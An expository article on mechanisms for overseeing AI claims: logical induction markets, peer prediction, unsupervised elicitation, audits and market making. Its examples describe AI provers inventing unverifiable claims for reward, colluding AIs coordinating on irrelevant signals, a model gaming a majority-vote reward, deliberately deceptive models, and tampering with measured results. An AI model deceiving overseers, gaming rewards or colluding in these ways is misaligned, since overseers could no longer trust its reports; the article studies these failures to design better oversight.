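Ordinary probability theory can't assign a probability to a mathematical claim that hasn't been settled yet, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic, any statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed any digits.

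*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires only that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited money by trading at those prices.

### A market in mathematical claims

A claim in this market is *settled* when a slow theorem prover proves or refutes it. By day *n*, the prover has listed every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters from some fixed axioms, such as those of arithmetic. Traders can buy or sell shares in any mathematical claim at that day's price. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%.

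The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader takes all the prices so far and computes what to buy and sell. Its computing time on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If the time needed to check claims grows exponentially, the trader soon won't have enough time to check them.

A trader can make money without judging whether a claim is true. If a claim costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, and the pair is certain to be worth $1. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from methods that combine experts' predictions. Each trader can remove one small inconsistency from the prices without interpreting the claims.

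### Valuing bets that haven't paid

Most bets in such a market are still open on any given day, so the theory needs a way to measure how well a trader is doing before the bets settle. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every combination of verdicts that the theorem prover hasn't ruled out. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in claim A at 20 cents and ten shares in claim B at 30 cents, for a total of $5.

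| A | B | Value of the shares, minus their cost |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | +$15 |
| True | False | +$5 |
| False | True | +$5 |
| False | False | −$5 |

At first the trader could lose $5. If the theorem prover then proves "A or B", the last row is no longer possible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead even if nobody ever proves A or B separately.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, across every day and every combination of verdicts still possible on that day. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

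The criterion loosens an older requirement that no bookmaker can offer a reasoner a set of bets that looks fair but is certain to lose money. A reasoner with limited computing power can't meet that requirement, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always win. A logical inductor may lose money to a clever trader, but only a limited amount if the trader's own risk is limited.

### Why a price of 60 cents can't last

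Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Claim *n* is that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when its input is *n*. The claim is easy to write down, but the theorem prover has to run the program to prove it and doesn't finish until day 10*n*. If the market prices every new claim at 60 cents, each share bought at that price will eventually bring a profit of 40 cents.

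A trader who buys a share every day does not exploit the market under the definition above. By day 1,000 it has bought 1,000 shares, and 100 of them have paid out, for a profit of $40. If the other 900 claims were false, it would lose $540 on them, for a net loss of $500. The theorem prover hasn't ruled out that outcome, and the possible loss keeps growing.

A patient trader holds only one share at a time. It buys a share in claim 1 on day 1 and collects $1 on day 10, then buys a share in claim 10 and collects $1 on day 100, and so on. It never risks more than 60 cents, and it earns 40 cents from each settlement, so its total profit grows without limit. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep pricing new claims at 60 cents. The same argument rules out prices that stay at least a fixed amount below $1, however long the proofs take.

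But the patient trader makes money extremely slowly. After a billion days, or 2.7 million years, it has collected on nine bets and earned $3.60. The criterion rules out the 60-cent price only because the market runs forever.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day *n* it works as follows:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders and makes a copy of each one for every whole-dollar budget. It shrinks a copy's orders if they could lose more than its budget under any verdicts still possible.
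2. It adds all the orders together, giving the *k*th trader with a budget of *b* dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b).
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order would gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever the verdicts turn out to be.

Step 3 keeps the combined order's total gains below $1 over all time, so no trader can exploit the market. If one could, its part of the combined order would gain without limit, while the weighted losses of all the others could never exceed $2. The combined order would then gain without limit too.

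In the example, a trader that sells shares at 60 cents loses 40 cents a share on every claim the theorem prover proves, until its budget runs out. Buyers like the patient trader remain, and the algorithm has to raise the price until they no longer want to buy. Later claims therefore start close to $1, long before anyone proves them.

Step 3 also requires each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. This matters for claims about their own prices, such as a claim that its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the claim is then true, and sell otherwise. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. When orders change gradually, a balancing price always exists, and for this claim it is very close to 50 cents.

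### Hardy and Ramanujan

The general form of the 60-cent argument is a theorem called *provability induction*. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n*. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

This holds no matter how fast the time needed to prove the theorems grows. For a sequence of claims that the axioms refute, the price approaches 0 in the same way.

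Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two mathematicians. Srinivasa Ramanujan often stated brilliant results without rigorous proof, and G. H. Hardy tried to verify them. In the analogy, Ramanujan produces the claims, Hardy's beliefs are the prices, and Hardy's slow checking is the theorem prover. Once enough claims have checked out, Hardy begins to trust new ones as soon as they arrive, even if their proofs are so long that his checking falls further behind.

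The Ramanujan in the theorem is never wrong, but a related theorem covers less reliable sources. If a fixed share of the claims is true, and no efficient method can pick out a group of them with a different share, their prices approach that share. For example, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents if the digits in question are too remote for any trader to predict. Conjectures from a mathematician who is right 80% of the time, with no detectable pattern to the mistakes, would sell for about 80 cents.

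Over time, prices also become consistent with the logical relations between claims. If exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

### When each verdict arrives before the next bet

Good prices can look bad for a long time when many claims share one verdict. In the earlier coin example, the right price is always 50 cents, but the average error never converges. A guarantee about average error therefore needs a condition on when verdicts arrive.

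The theorem that supplies this condition is called *unbiasedness from feedback*. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be claims that a polynomial-time program can write down, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let T(φᵢ) be 1 if they prove φᵢ and 0 if they refute it. Weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 determine how much each claim counts. A polynomial-time program must be able to produce a rule that sets each weight from the prices so far and changes it gradually as they change, and the weights must add up to infinity. Suppose there are betting days f(1) < f(2) < … such that:

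- wᵢ is 0 on every other day;
- f(n) is greater than *n*, and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n);
- a program can work out the verdict on the claim of day f(n) in time at most a fixed multiple of f(n + 1).

Then, as *n* grows,

Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − T(φᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ → 0,

where both sums run from i = 1 to *n*.

The last condition on the betting days roughly means that a trader can find out how each bet turned out before placing the next one. The average price of the chosen claims then approaches the share of them that are true. No efficient way of choosing bets can find a lasting bias, including one that looks for overpriced claims. In the coin example, the theorem covers only one prediction per coin.

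Logical induction can also handle a fixed delay, as separate copies of a learner can. If a prover makes one claim a month and every verdict takes a year, the theorem applies to each calendar month's claims as a separate series, so the average error over all twelve series also approaches zero. If the delay keeps growing, no fixed number of series is enough to ensure that each claim is settled before the next one in its series.

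### Claims that never settle

The chosen axioms neither prove nor refute some mathematical claims. Shares in these claims never pay out, but their prices still converge, because a trader could exploit endless swings by buying low and selling high. The limit is strictly between $0 and $1.

The final price can't be $0, because a trader with $1 could exploit a market whose price kept falling towards it. The trader spends 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. It can never lose more than $1, but its possible gains have no limit, because it keeps collecting shares and each might be worth $1 as long as the theorem prover never rules the claim out. The same strategy in reverse rules out a final price of $1.

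Whether a claim settles depends on the axioms. A logical inductor settles the claim that there are infinitely many primes because the axioms of arithmetic prove it, even though no finite list of primes can show it. Outside mathematics there is usually no agreed set of axioms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that ordinary prediction markets can't be applied directly to questions that have no fixed rule for resolving them.

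Some open-ended claims are still easy to bet on. Someone selling a share in the claim that an asteroid will one day hit the Earth can pay the buyer $1 if one hits. If the claim is that no asteroid ever will, the seller can pay $1 now and take it back if one hits.

A claim that combines both kinds is harder. An example is the claim that some row in an infinite grid of black and white squares is entirely black. No finite part of the grid can prove or refute this, and even a payment rule that seems fair can reward the claim when it is false. Under one such rule, we look at the first *n* rows and *n* columns on day *n*, and the holder of a share keeps $1 for as long as some row looks entirely black. If every row *k* begins with 2*k* black squares and then has a white one, no row is entirely black. But row *n* looks black on day *n*, so the holder keeps the dollar for ever.

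Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir proved that no program can turn every claim with more than three alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" into a series of payments, each based on finite evidence, that approaches $1 if the claim is true and $0 if it is false. If a program could do this, every such claim would be equivalent to a three-layer claim about the limit of the payments, but some claims with more layers have no three-layer equivalent. The grid claim has only two layers, but the limit lemma, a standard result in computability theory, rules out a general rule even for two-layer claims.

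He proposed settling these claims with a game. The holder of a share in the grid claim names a row, and the seller then names a column. If that square is black, the holder gets $1. In general, whoever makes a "there is" claim must produce an example, and whoever disputes a "for every" claim picks the case to test. The players take turns, much as two AIs do in a debate. Pallavi Sudhir showed how to build a market in which the price approaches $1 if some program can always win for the holder, and $0 if some program can always win for the seller.

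These prices reflect whether anyone will find the winning moves, not necessarily whether the claim is true. If a black row exists but nobody can find it, a share in the claim pays nothing even though the claim is true. Debate has a similar weakness when one AI is right but can't find the flaw in the other's argument. Pallavi Sudhir had no result for claims on which neither side has a winning program, and none on how soon the prices become reasonable. More recently, *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) addressed the related problem of valuing information from a seller who knows more than the buyer.

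### From prices to rewards

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote about beliefs and did not discuss rewarding an AI, so applying their theorems to a prover is an inference. One way to apply them is to give the prover Ramanujan's role of producing the claims. Critics trade shares in those claims, audits settle some of them, and the overseer uses the prices of the rest to reward the prover.

The overseer can then extend the trust a prover earns on audited claims to unaudited claims that follow the same pattern. Random audits help ensure that the unaudited claims do follow it, because the overseer picks which claims to audit after the prover has made them. If 98% of audited claims have been true over many reports, and no critic can find a group of claims that is true less often, 98 cents is a reasonable price for each unaudited claim.

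This reasoning fails if the prover can choose claims that will never be settled. Suppose it reports medical trial results truthfully, which an audit can check, but often invents reasons why patients dropped out, which nobody can establish afterwards. If the invented reasons sell for 99 cents, a critic who has noticed the pattern can't force the price down. The critic could lose 1 cent on each share it sells, and no verdict ever confirms that it was right. Its possible loss reaches $1 after 100 sales and keeps growing, so a critic with a limited budget has to stop, and the prover can keep earning 99 cents for invented reasons.

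Settlement also matters when the price is right on average. If 20% of a prover's claims are lies and no critic can tell which, true and false claims all sell for about 80 cents. Lying lowers the price of the prover's later claims, but within any batch the prover earns as much for a lie as for a true claim, so training doesn't favour honest answers. The overseer could pay 80 cents at first, then add 20 cents if the claim proves true or take back the 80 cents if it proves false. The prover would then earn more for true claims than for lies, but only on claims that settle.

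This situation is more likely when the prover is much more capable than its critics. The criterion protects the market only against traders with limited computing time, and a stronger prover may be able to choose false claims that none of these traders can recognise as false.

### Guarantees only in the long run

The theorems don't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. Similarly, a prover could tell the truth for years and then sell one disastrous falsehood at 99 cents without contradicting any of the theorems. These guarantees are therefore useful to an overseer only in low-stakes settings.

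Nor can anyone know in general how long to wait. If a program could calculate how long the price of any provable claim takes to come within a given distance of $1, people could use it to find out whether a given claim is provable. They would wait the calculated time for smaller and smaller distances and check whether the price was ever too low. But no program can decide which claims are provable, for much the same reason that none can decide which programs halt.

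The algorithm is extremely slow because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and compare them to other idealised theories of learning that later inspired practical methods. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computing a reasoner needs for a given task.

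Logical induction has still proved useful as an ideal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an AI agent could use it to estimate whether another agent will cooperate while the first agent is still searching for a proof. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses bettors with limited abilities in a training objective for language models.

### Testing promises by acting on them

A logical inductor learns from proofs, but an overseer can sometimes learn more by following advice and seeing what happens. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), partly inspired by logical induction, addresses this case. An agent faces a long series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It considers many *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a specific reward for taking it. The agent also gives its own estimate of the reward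 it will get.

A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by taking its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in those tests grows without limit.

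Together, the conditions force the agent to take good offers. If a hypothesis always promises 0.6 and delivers it, the agent can reject it only a limited number of times, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must then earn that much on average. For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a different remote binary digit of π each time. If it can't predict the digits, it learns that they are worth 0.5 on average and takes the 0.6.

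Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n·i²) for the *i*th hypothesis in round *n*.

Over a million rounds, this gives the first hypothesis a total allowance of about 14.4. If it promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5, it loses 0.4 each time it is tested at its full promise, so the allowance covers fewer than 40 such tests. The allowance never stops completely, so the hypothesis will get another chance if its advice improves.

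An overseer might use a similar auction to choose between plans from several AIs, though this is again an inference. Each AI would state how much its plan will save, and only those whose plans saved that much would keep enough credit to win often. The overseer would never need to know what the rejected plans would have achieved. But it would have to carry out some bad plans to test them, and an AI that could tamper with the measured savings would appear to have achieved what it stated. The theory also covers only the reward in the current round, so a plan that saves money now and causes damage later would look successful.

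The agent's guarantees again hold only in the limit, and they require it to have more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time bound must itself exceed that bound, though only slightly. An overseer with less computing power than the prover therefore can't cover every strategy the prover can run.

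## What if the truth never arrives?

A market can't keep a prover honest about claims whose truth is never revealed. Suppose an AI reads the records of an old drug trial and reports, for each patient who dropped out, whether side effects were the reason. Nobody asked the patients at the time, and they can't be reached now, so an audit would have nothing to compare the report with. The overseer can still give the same records to another AI and reward each AI according to what the other reports.

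In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced what economists call *peer prediction*. A report earns more the better it helps predict someone else's report on the same question.

### Two AIs and one set of records

Suppose side effects caused half of the dropouts, and AIs A and B each read a patient's records correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their readings then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If A reports *a* and B reports *b*, A earns

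ln(P(b | a) / P(b)),

where P(b) is the probability of B's report before anyone sees A's, and P(b | a) is the probability afterwards. A "yes" from A raises the probability of a "yes" from B from 50% to 68%. A match therefore earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31, and a mismatch loses 0.45. On average, A earns:

| What A does | If B is honest | If B always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its reading honestly | 0.07 | −0.07 |
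| Reports the opposite | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Always says "yes" | −0.07 | 0.31 |

If B is honest, A does best by being honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if B always says "yes", A does best by always saying "yes", so that is also an equilibrium. The second equilibrium gives more than four times the reward, and neither AI has to open the records.

The overseer can remove this advantage by recalculating the probabilities from the AIs' reports. If both AIs always say "yes", P(b) is already 1, so A's report adds nothing and both get a reward of 0. Honesty then gives a higher reward, provided that the effort of reading a patient's records subtracts less than 0.07. The AIs can get round this by coordinating on something irrelevant, such as saying "yes" for every patient with an even ID number. Half of the reports are then "yes" and the two AIs always match, so each gets ln(1/0.5) = 0.69,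 about ten times the reward for honesty.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that a scheme can't guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium if it uses only the reports and doesn't know in advance how honest reports would be distributed. Their example was students who grade each other's essays and can see the length and the spelling mistakes without reading closely. In some experiments people reported truthfully, but in one they settled on uninformative answers.

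Training can lead to such an equilibrium too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with three billion parameters that earned a reward whenever its answer to a science question matched the majority answer among its own attempts. In two examples from late in training, one about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, the model worked out the right answer, then wrote 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

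The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks people to answer a question and predict how others will answer. It pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. In slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen use a puzzle to explain why predictions can reveal knowledge. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The small circle turns four times, but most people think it turns three times. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to expect many fours. If 20% of people answer four and the average prediction was 5%, four earns the higher payment. However, Prelec's method needs infinitely many participants to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium.

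### A small model that scores large ones

Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a small model called the *expert* makes predictions used to score them, without having to determine whether any answer is right. To score model A, the expert calculates the probability of model B's answer, first without seeing A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, summed over every choice of B.

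In the training experiment, the researchers first made a model with eight billion parameters deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. An expert model with only 135 million parameters then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which had been told to deceive. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Training it with rewards from an ordinary AI judge restored less, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

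The researchers also used peer prediction to rank models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The larger models tended to score higher. This test did not involve deception. The deception tests used models with at most 27 billion parameters. In those tests, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the judge.

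Qiu and colleagues explain this result by saying that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies heavily on what it reads. An honest answer therefore helps it a lot, and a deceptive one hurts it a lot. The same reasoning suggests that a more capable expert may do this job worse, and in one comparison it did. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. Results also varied by subject. Average scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 across sets of mathematics questions, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate answers tended to score higher. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to check whether the method works for a given expert and subject.

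The method needs no human checking. Scoring about 37,000 questions with two participants took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, roughly two to three times as long as using an AI judge.

In theory, honesty is the most profitable equilibrium if all the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's honest answers are related. Each participant also has only one private answer to report or distort, so the theorem leaves out irrelevant signals like the ID numbers. Qiu and colleagues proved a second theorem for models with different beliefs, which guarantees that no participant can gain more than ε by lying alone if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

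(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + K/δ).

Here, I is the limit on how much one honest answer can reveal about another, L is the limit on how far the models' beliefs differ, K is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 5% and four possible answers, the guarantee requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free-form answers of up to 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million of each. The experiments used far fewer, so this theorem doesn't explain their success.

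Neither theorem covers participants who lie together. When two or three of four participants were told to deceive, a seven-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A smaller expert did better, and a single participant that switched from deception to honesty generally raised its own score. However, the deceptive models had not been trained to coordinate their lies, and a reward for agreement might teach them to do so. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, but in their slides they call such remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions."

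The slides also describe a problem that can arise without collusion. If A knows something nobody else knows, revealing it doesn't help predict anyone else's answer, so A gets no reward for it. The most capable prover in a group may therefore gain by reporting only what its weaker peers could have noticed.

### Answers that fit together

A developer can also look for agreement within a single model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a large set of claims as true or false so that each label was easy to predict from the others. If yᵢ is the label for claim xᵢ, the score for a set of labels is

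α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two terms. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct, for example, so labelling both "true" counts as a contradiction. Without this penalty, the model could get a high score by giving every claim the same label. On one task this almost always happened.

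The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
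| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% (labels from people) | 68.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People got only about 60% on the last task, so training on the model's own labels brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. On average, it matched an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming.

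Consistency alone can't explain these results. Suppose a model labels "honesty does less harm than lying" and "writing correct code does less harm than cheating on software tests" as true, and the reverse of each as false. If it flips all four labels, they still don't contradict one another, and together they describe a world where dishonesty does less harm than honesty. The model produces the original labels because it has learned from human writing that honesty usually does less harm. Similarly, a theorem in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that the method succeeds when what the model learned before this training closely approximates the process that produced the data.

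The method can therefore only find a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. It is more dangerous when something other than truth stands out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that takes less compute, along with several others, on political statements. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Performance also fell when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, whether or not that solution was right. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only sometimes.

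Repeated training can make a false consensus stronger. If a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, rewarding it for matching its most common answer favours the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the most common answer towards 100%, whether or not it is right. Keeping the model's answers varied doesn't solve this. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), methods that treat all answers alike can keep the model giving the right answer some of the time, but can't make it overtake a more common wrong one.

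AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists two further open questions: whether consistency training can correct a model that starts out misaligned, and whether making answers consistent on a fixed set of questions makes them consistent in general. A dishonest model with a coherent false story would be a hard case for both.

### What a few audits change

Audits can distinguish true answers from false ones that are equally consistent. Suppose a drug trial is recent enough for the overseer to phone some of the patients. Reading a patient's records costs an AI 0.06 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. An AI that bases its answers on ID numbers is right half of the time, at no cost.

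In the plain scheme, the overseer phones each patient with probability *p* and pays the AI 1 if its report was right and 0 if it was wrong. For patients the overseer doesn't phone, the AI gets a fixed payment. Honest reading pays if

0.8p − 0.06 ≥ 0.5p,

so the overseer has to phone 20% of the patients. This is the deterrence condition for audits with no fine. It doesn't depend on what other AIs do.

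The overseer might hope to phone fewer patients by using peer prediction for the rest, for example by paying 1 whenever two AIs' reports match. But the AIs then earn 1 for every unchecked patient if they both go by ID numbers, and only 0.68 on average if they are honest. Honesty pays both of them better only if

0.8p + 0.68(1 − p) − 0.06 ≥ 0.5p + (1 − p),

which means phoning at least 61% of the patients. To make one AI abandon the ID numbers while the other still uses them, the overseer would have to phone 70%.

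Gao and colleagues proved, under fairly natural conditions, that none of the general-purpose peer prediction schemes they knew of could beat plain checks in this comparison. Plain checks only have to make honesty worthwhile for each agent separately. Peer prediction also rewards each agent for going along with the others, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the broader conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It cites evidence that, once people are working reasonably hard, peer prediction scores respond to changes in effort about as well as scores from random checks on 20% of tasks. This could save an employer a lot of money if experts are expensive. But the paper assumes that people truthfully report what they find, so its analysis covers lazy workers but not dishonest ones.

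The overseer also can't check claims about the patients in the old trial. Checks on other patients would encourage the AI to be honest about these only if it couldn't tell which patients the overseer could phone.

### Predicting where the overseer will end up

If nothing outside the overseer can settle a claim, the overseer's own considered opinion might have to do. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training an AI to predict that opinion:

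1. One model, the *market maker*, predicts how likely the overseer will think a claim is at the end of the process.
2. Another model, the *trader*, writes an argument that moves this prediction as far as it can.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. These steps repeat until the prediction stops moving.
4. The overseer reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The market maker's reward depends on how close its predictions came.

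Suppose the market maker starts by giving a 60% probability to the claim that side effects caused most of the dropouts. The trader points out that many patients complained of nausea, and the probability rises to 85%. The trader then shows that patients on the placebo complained just as often, and the probability falls to 50%. If no further argument changes it, 50% is the final answer. After training, the developer discards the trader and uses only the market maker, which should have learned to give the final answer straight away.

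The proposal assumes that the overseer's opinion would stop changing after enough arguments, and that it would settle somewhere sensible. Commenters questioned both assumptions. For every answer, including the right one, there may be some argument that moves the overseer away from it, in which case the trader could always change the overseer's opinion again. One commenter asked what would have happened if the question had been whether liberal democracy is a good idea, and it had been posed in 1690, since people are still arguing about it. Hubinger replied that nobody yet knows how a market maker would handle a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training.

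An opinion can also stop changing for a bad reason, such as an argument that persuades the overseer to read nothing else. Hubinger accepted that a false argument might remain more convincing than any true one even after the overseer has heard every reply. He hoped that letting the trader question earlier copies of itself would expose lies. The trader must also care only about the effect of its current argument, because otherwise it could earn more by releasing what it knows in small pieces.

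Another objection was that market making requires more of the overseer than debate does. Suppose the task is to check the sum of a thousand numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. Debaters can narrow the dispute down in about ten halvings. In market making, the overseer has no reason to trust the sum of either half and has to see about a thousand additions. Hubinger suggested letting arguments include the market maker's own answers to smaller problems. A commenter pointed out that these answers could be circular, and so consistent with each other but false. For example, the market maker might justify 8 − 5 = 2 with 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 with 8 − 5 = 2.

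In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried market making on questions about facts, common sense and ethics, each with two possible answers. The same language model played both roles, and no human gave a final opinion. The process ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 20 percentage points of each other. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models but changed little for most others. Two models became less accurate on four of the five tests.

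These results provide little evidence about Hubinger's assumptions. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them, so no trader had learned which false arguments work. Part of the gain could also come from the extra reasoning, because the comparison was with the model's first answer. Predictions of 45%, 55% and 65% would count as settled, even though they crossed from below 50% to above it.

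### Buying information to judge information

A trader rewarded for changing someone's mind can gain by leaving out context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40% and a second that would then lower it to 20%. If the buyer values information by the improvement it expects in its log reward, the first fact alone is worth 0.31 and the two together only 0.04, so the seller withholds the second.

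Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy for markets is to have an AI agent inspect each offer of information for the buyer. Before paying for an offer, the agent can buy information about whether it is misleading, and it can check that information the same way, down to a fixed depth. The agent has to remember what it buys along the way. In one of their examples, a buyer learns that rice is unhealthy and that raw legumes are toxic, then learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it uses the fact about boiling only to decide which warnings to buy and then forgets it, it will eat the rice. They proved that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this method as with any other that relies only on information it has paid for.

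For training, they propose a version that extends market making to decisions of any kind. Copies of a model take turns supplying information until none of them expects a positive reward for adding more. The overseer then uses everything it has learned to judge how much each piece improved the decision at the time, and rewards it accordingly. In the example with the 10% event, the misleading fact now gets a reward of −0.05, because it moved the buyer from 10% to 40% when 20% was right. The correction gets 0.09. At equilibrium, the first copy chooses information that no later copy would be rewarded for overturning, and the others add nothing.

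This scheme assumes that the overseer draws the right conclusion from whatever information it has, so its opinion can be wrong only because something is missing. But the missing information may cost too much to supply. Suppose there is a low-cost argument for the right answer and a low-cost but misleading reply, and rebutting that reply would cost 100. No copy will make the rebuttal if the reward is less than 100, so the copy that goes first won't make the argument at all, and the overseer keeps its original, wrong opinion. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the overseer can never lose more than roughly the cost of defending the right answer.
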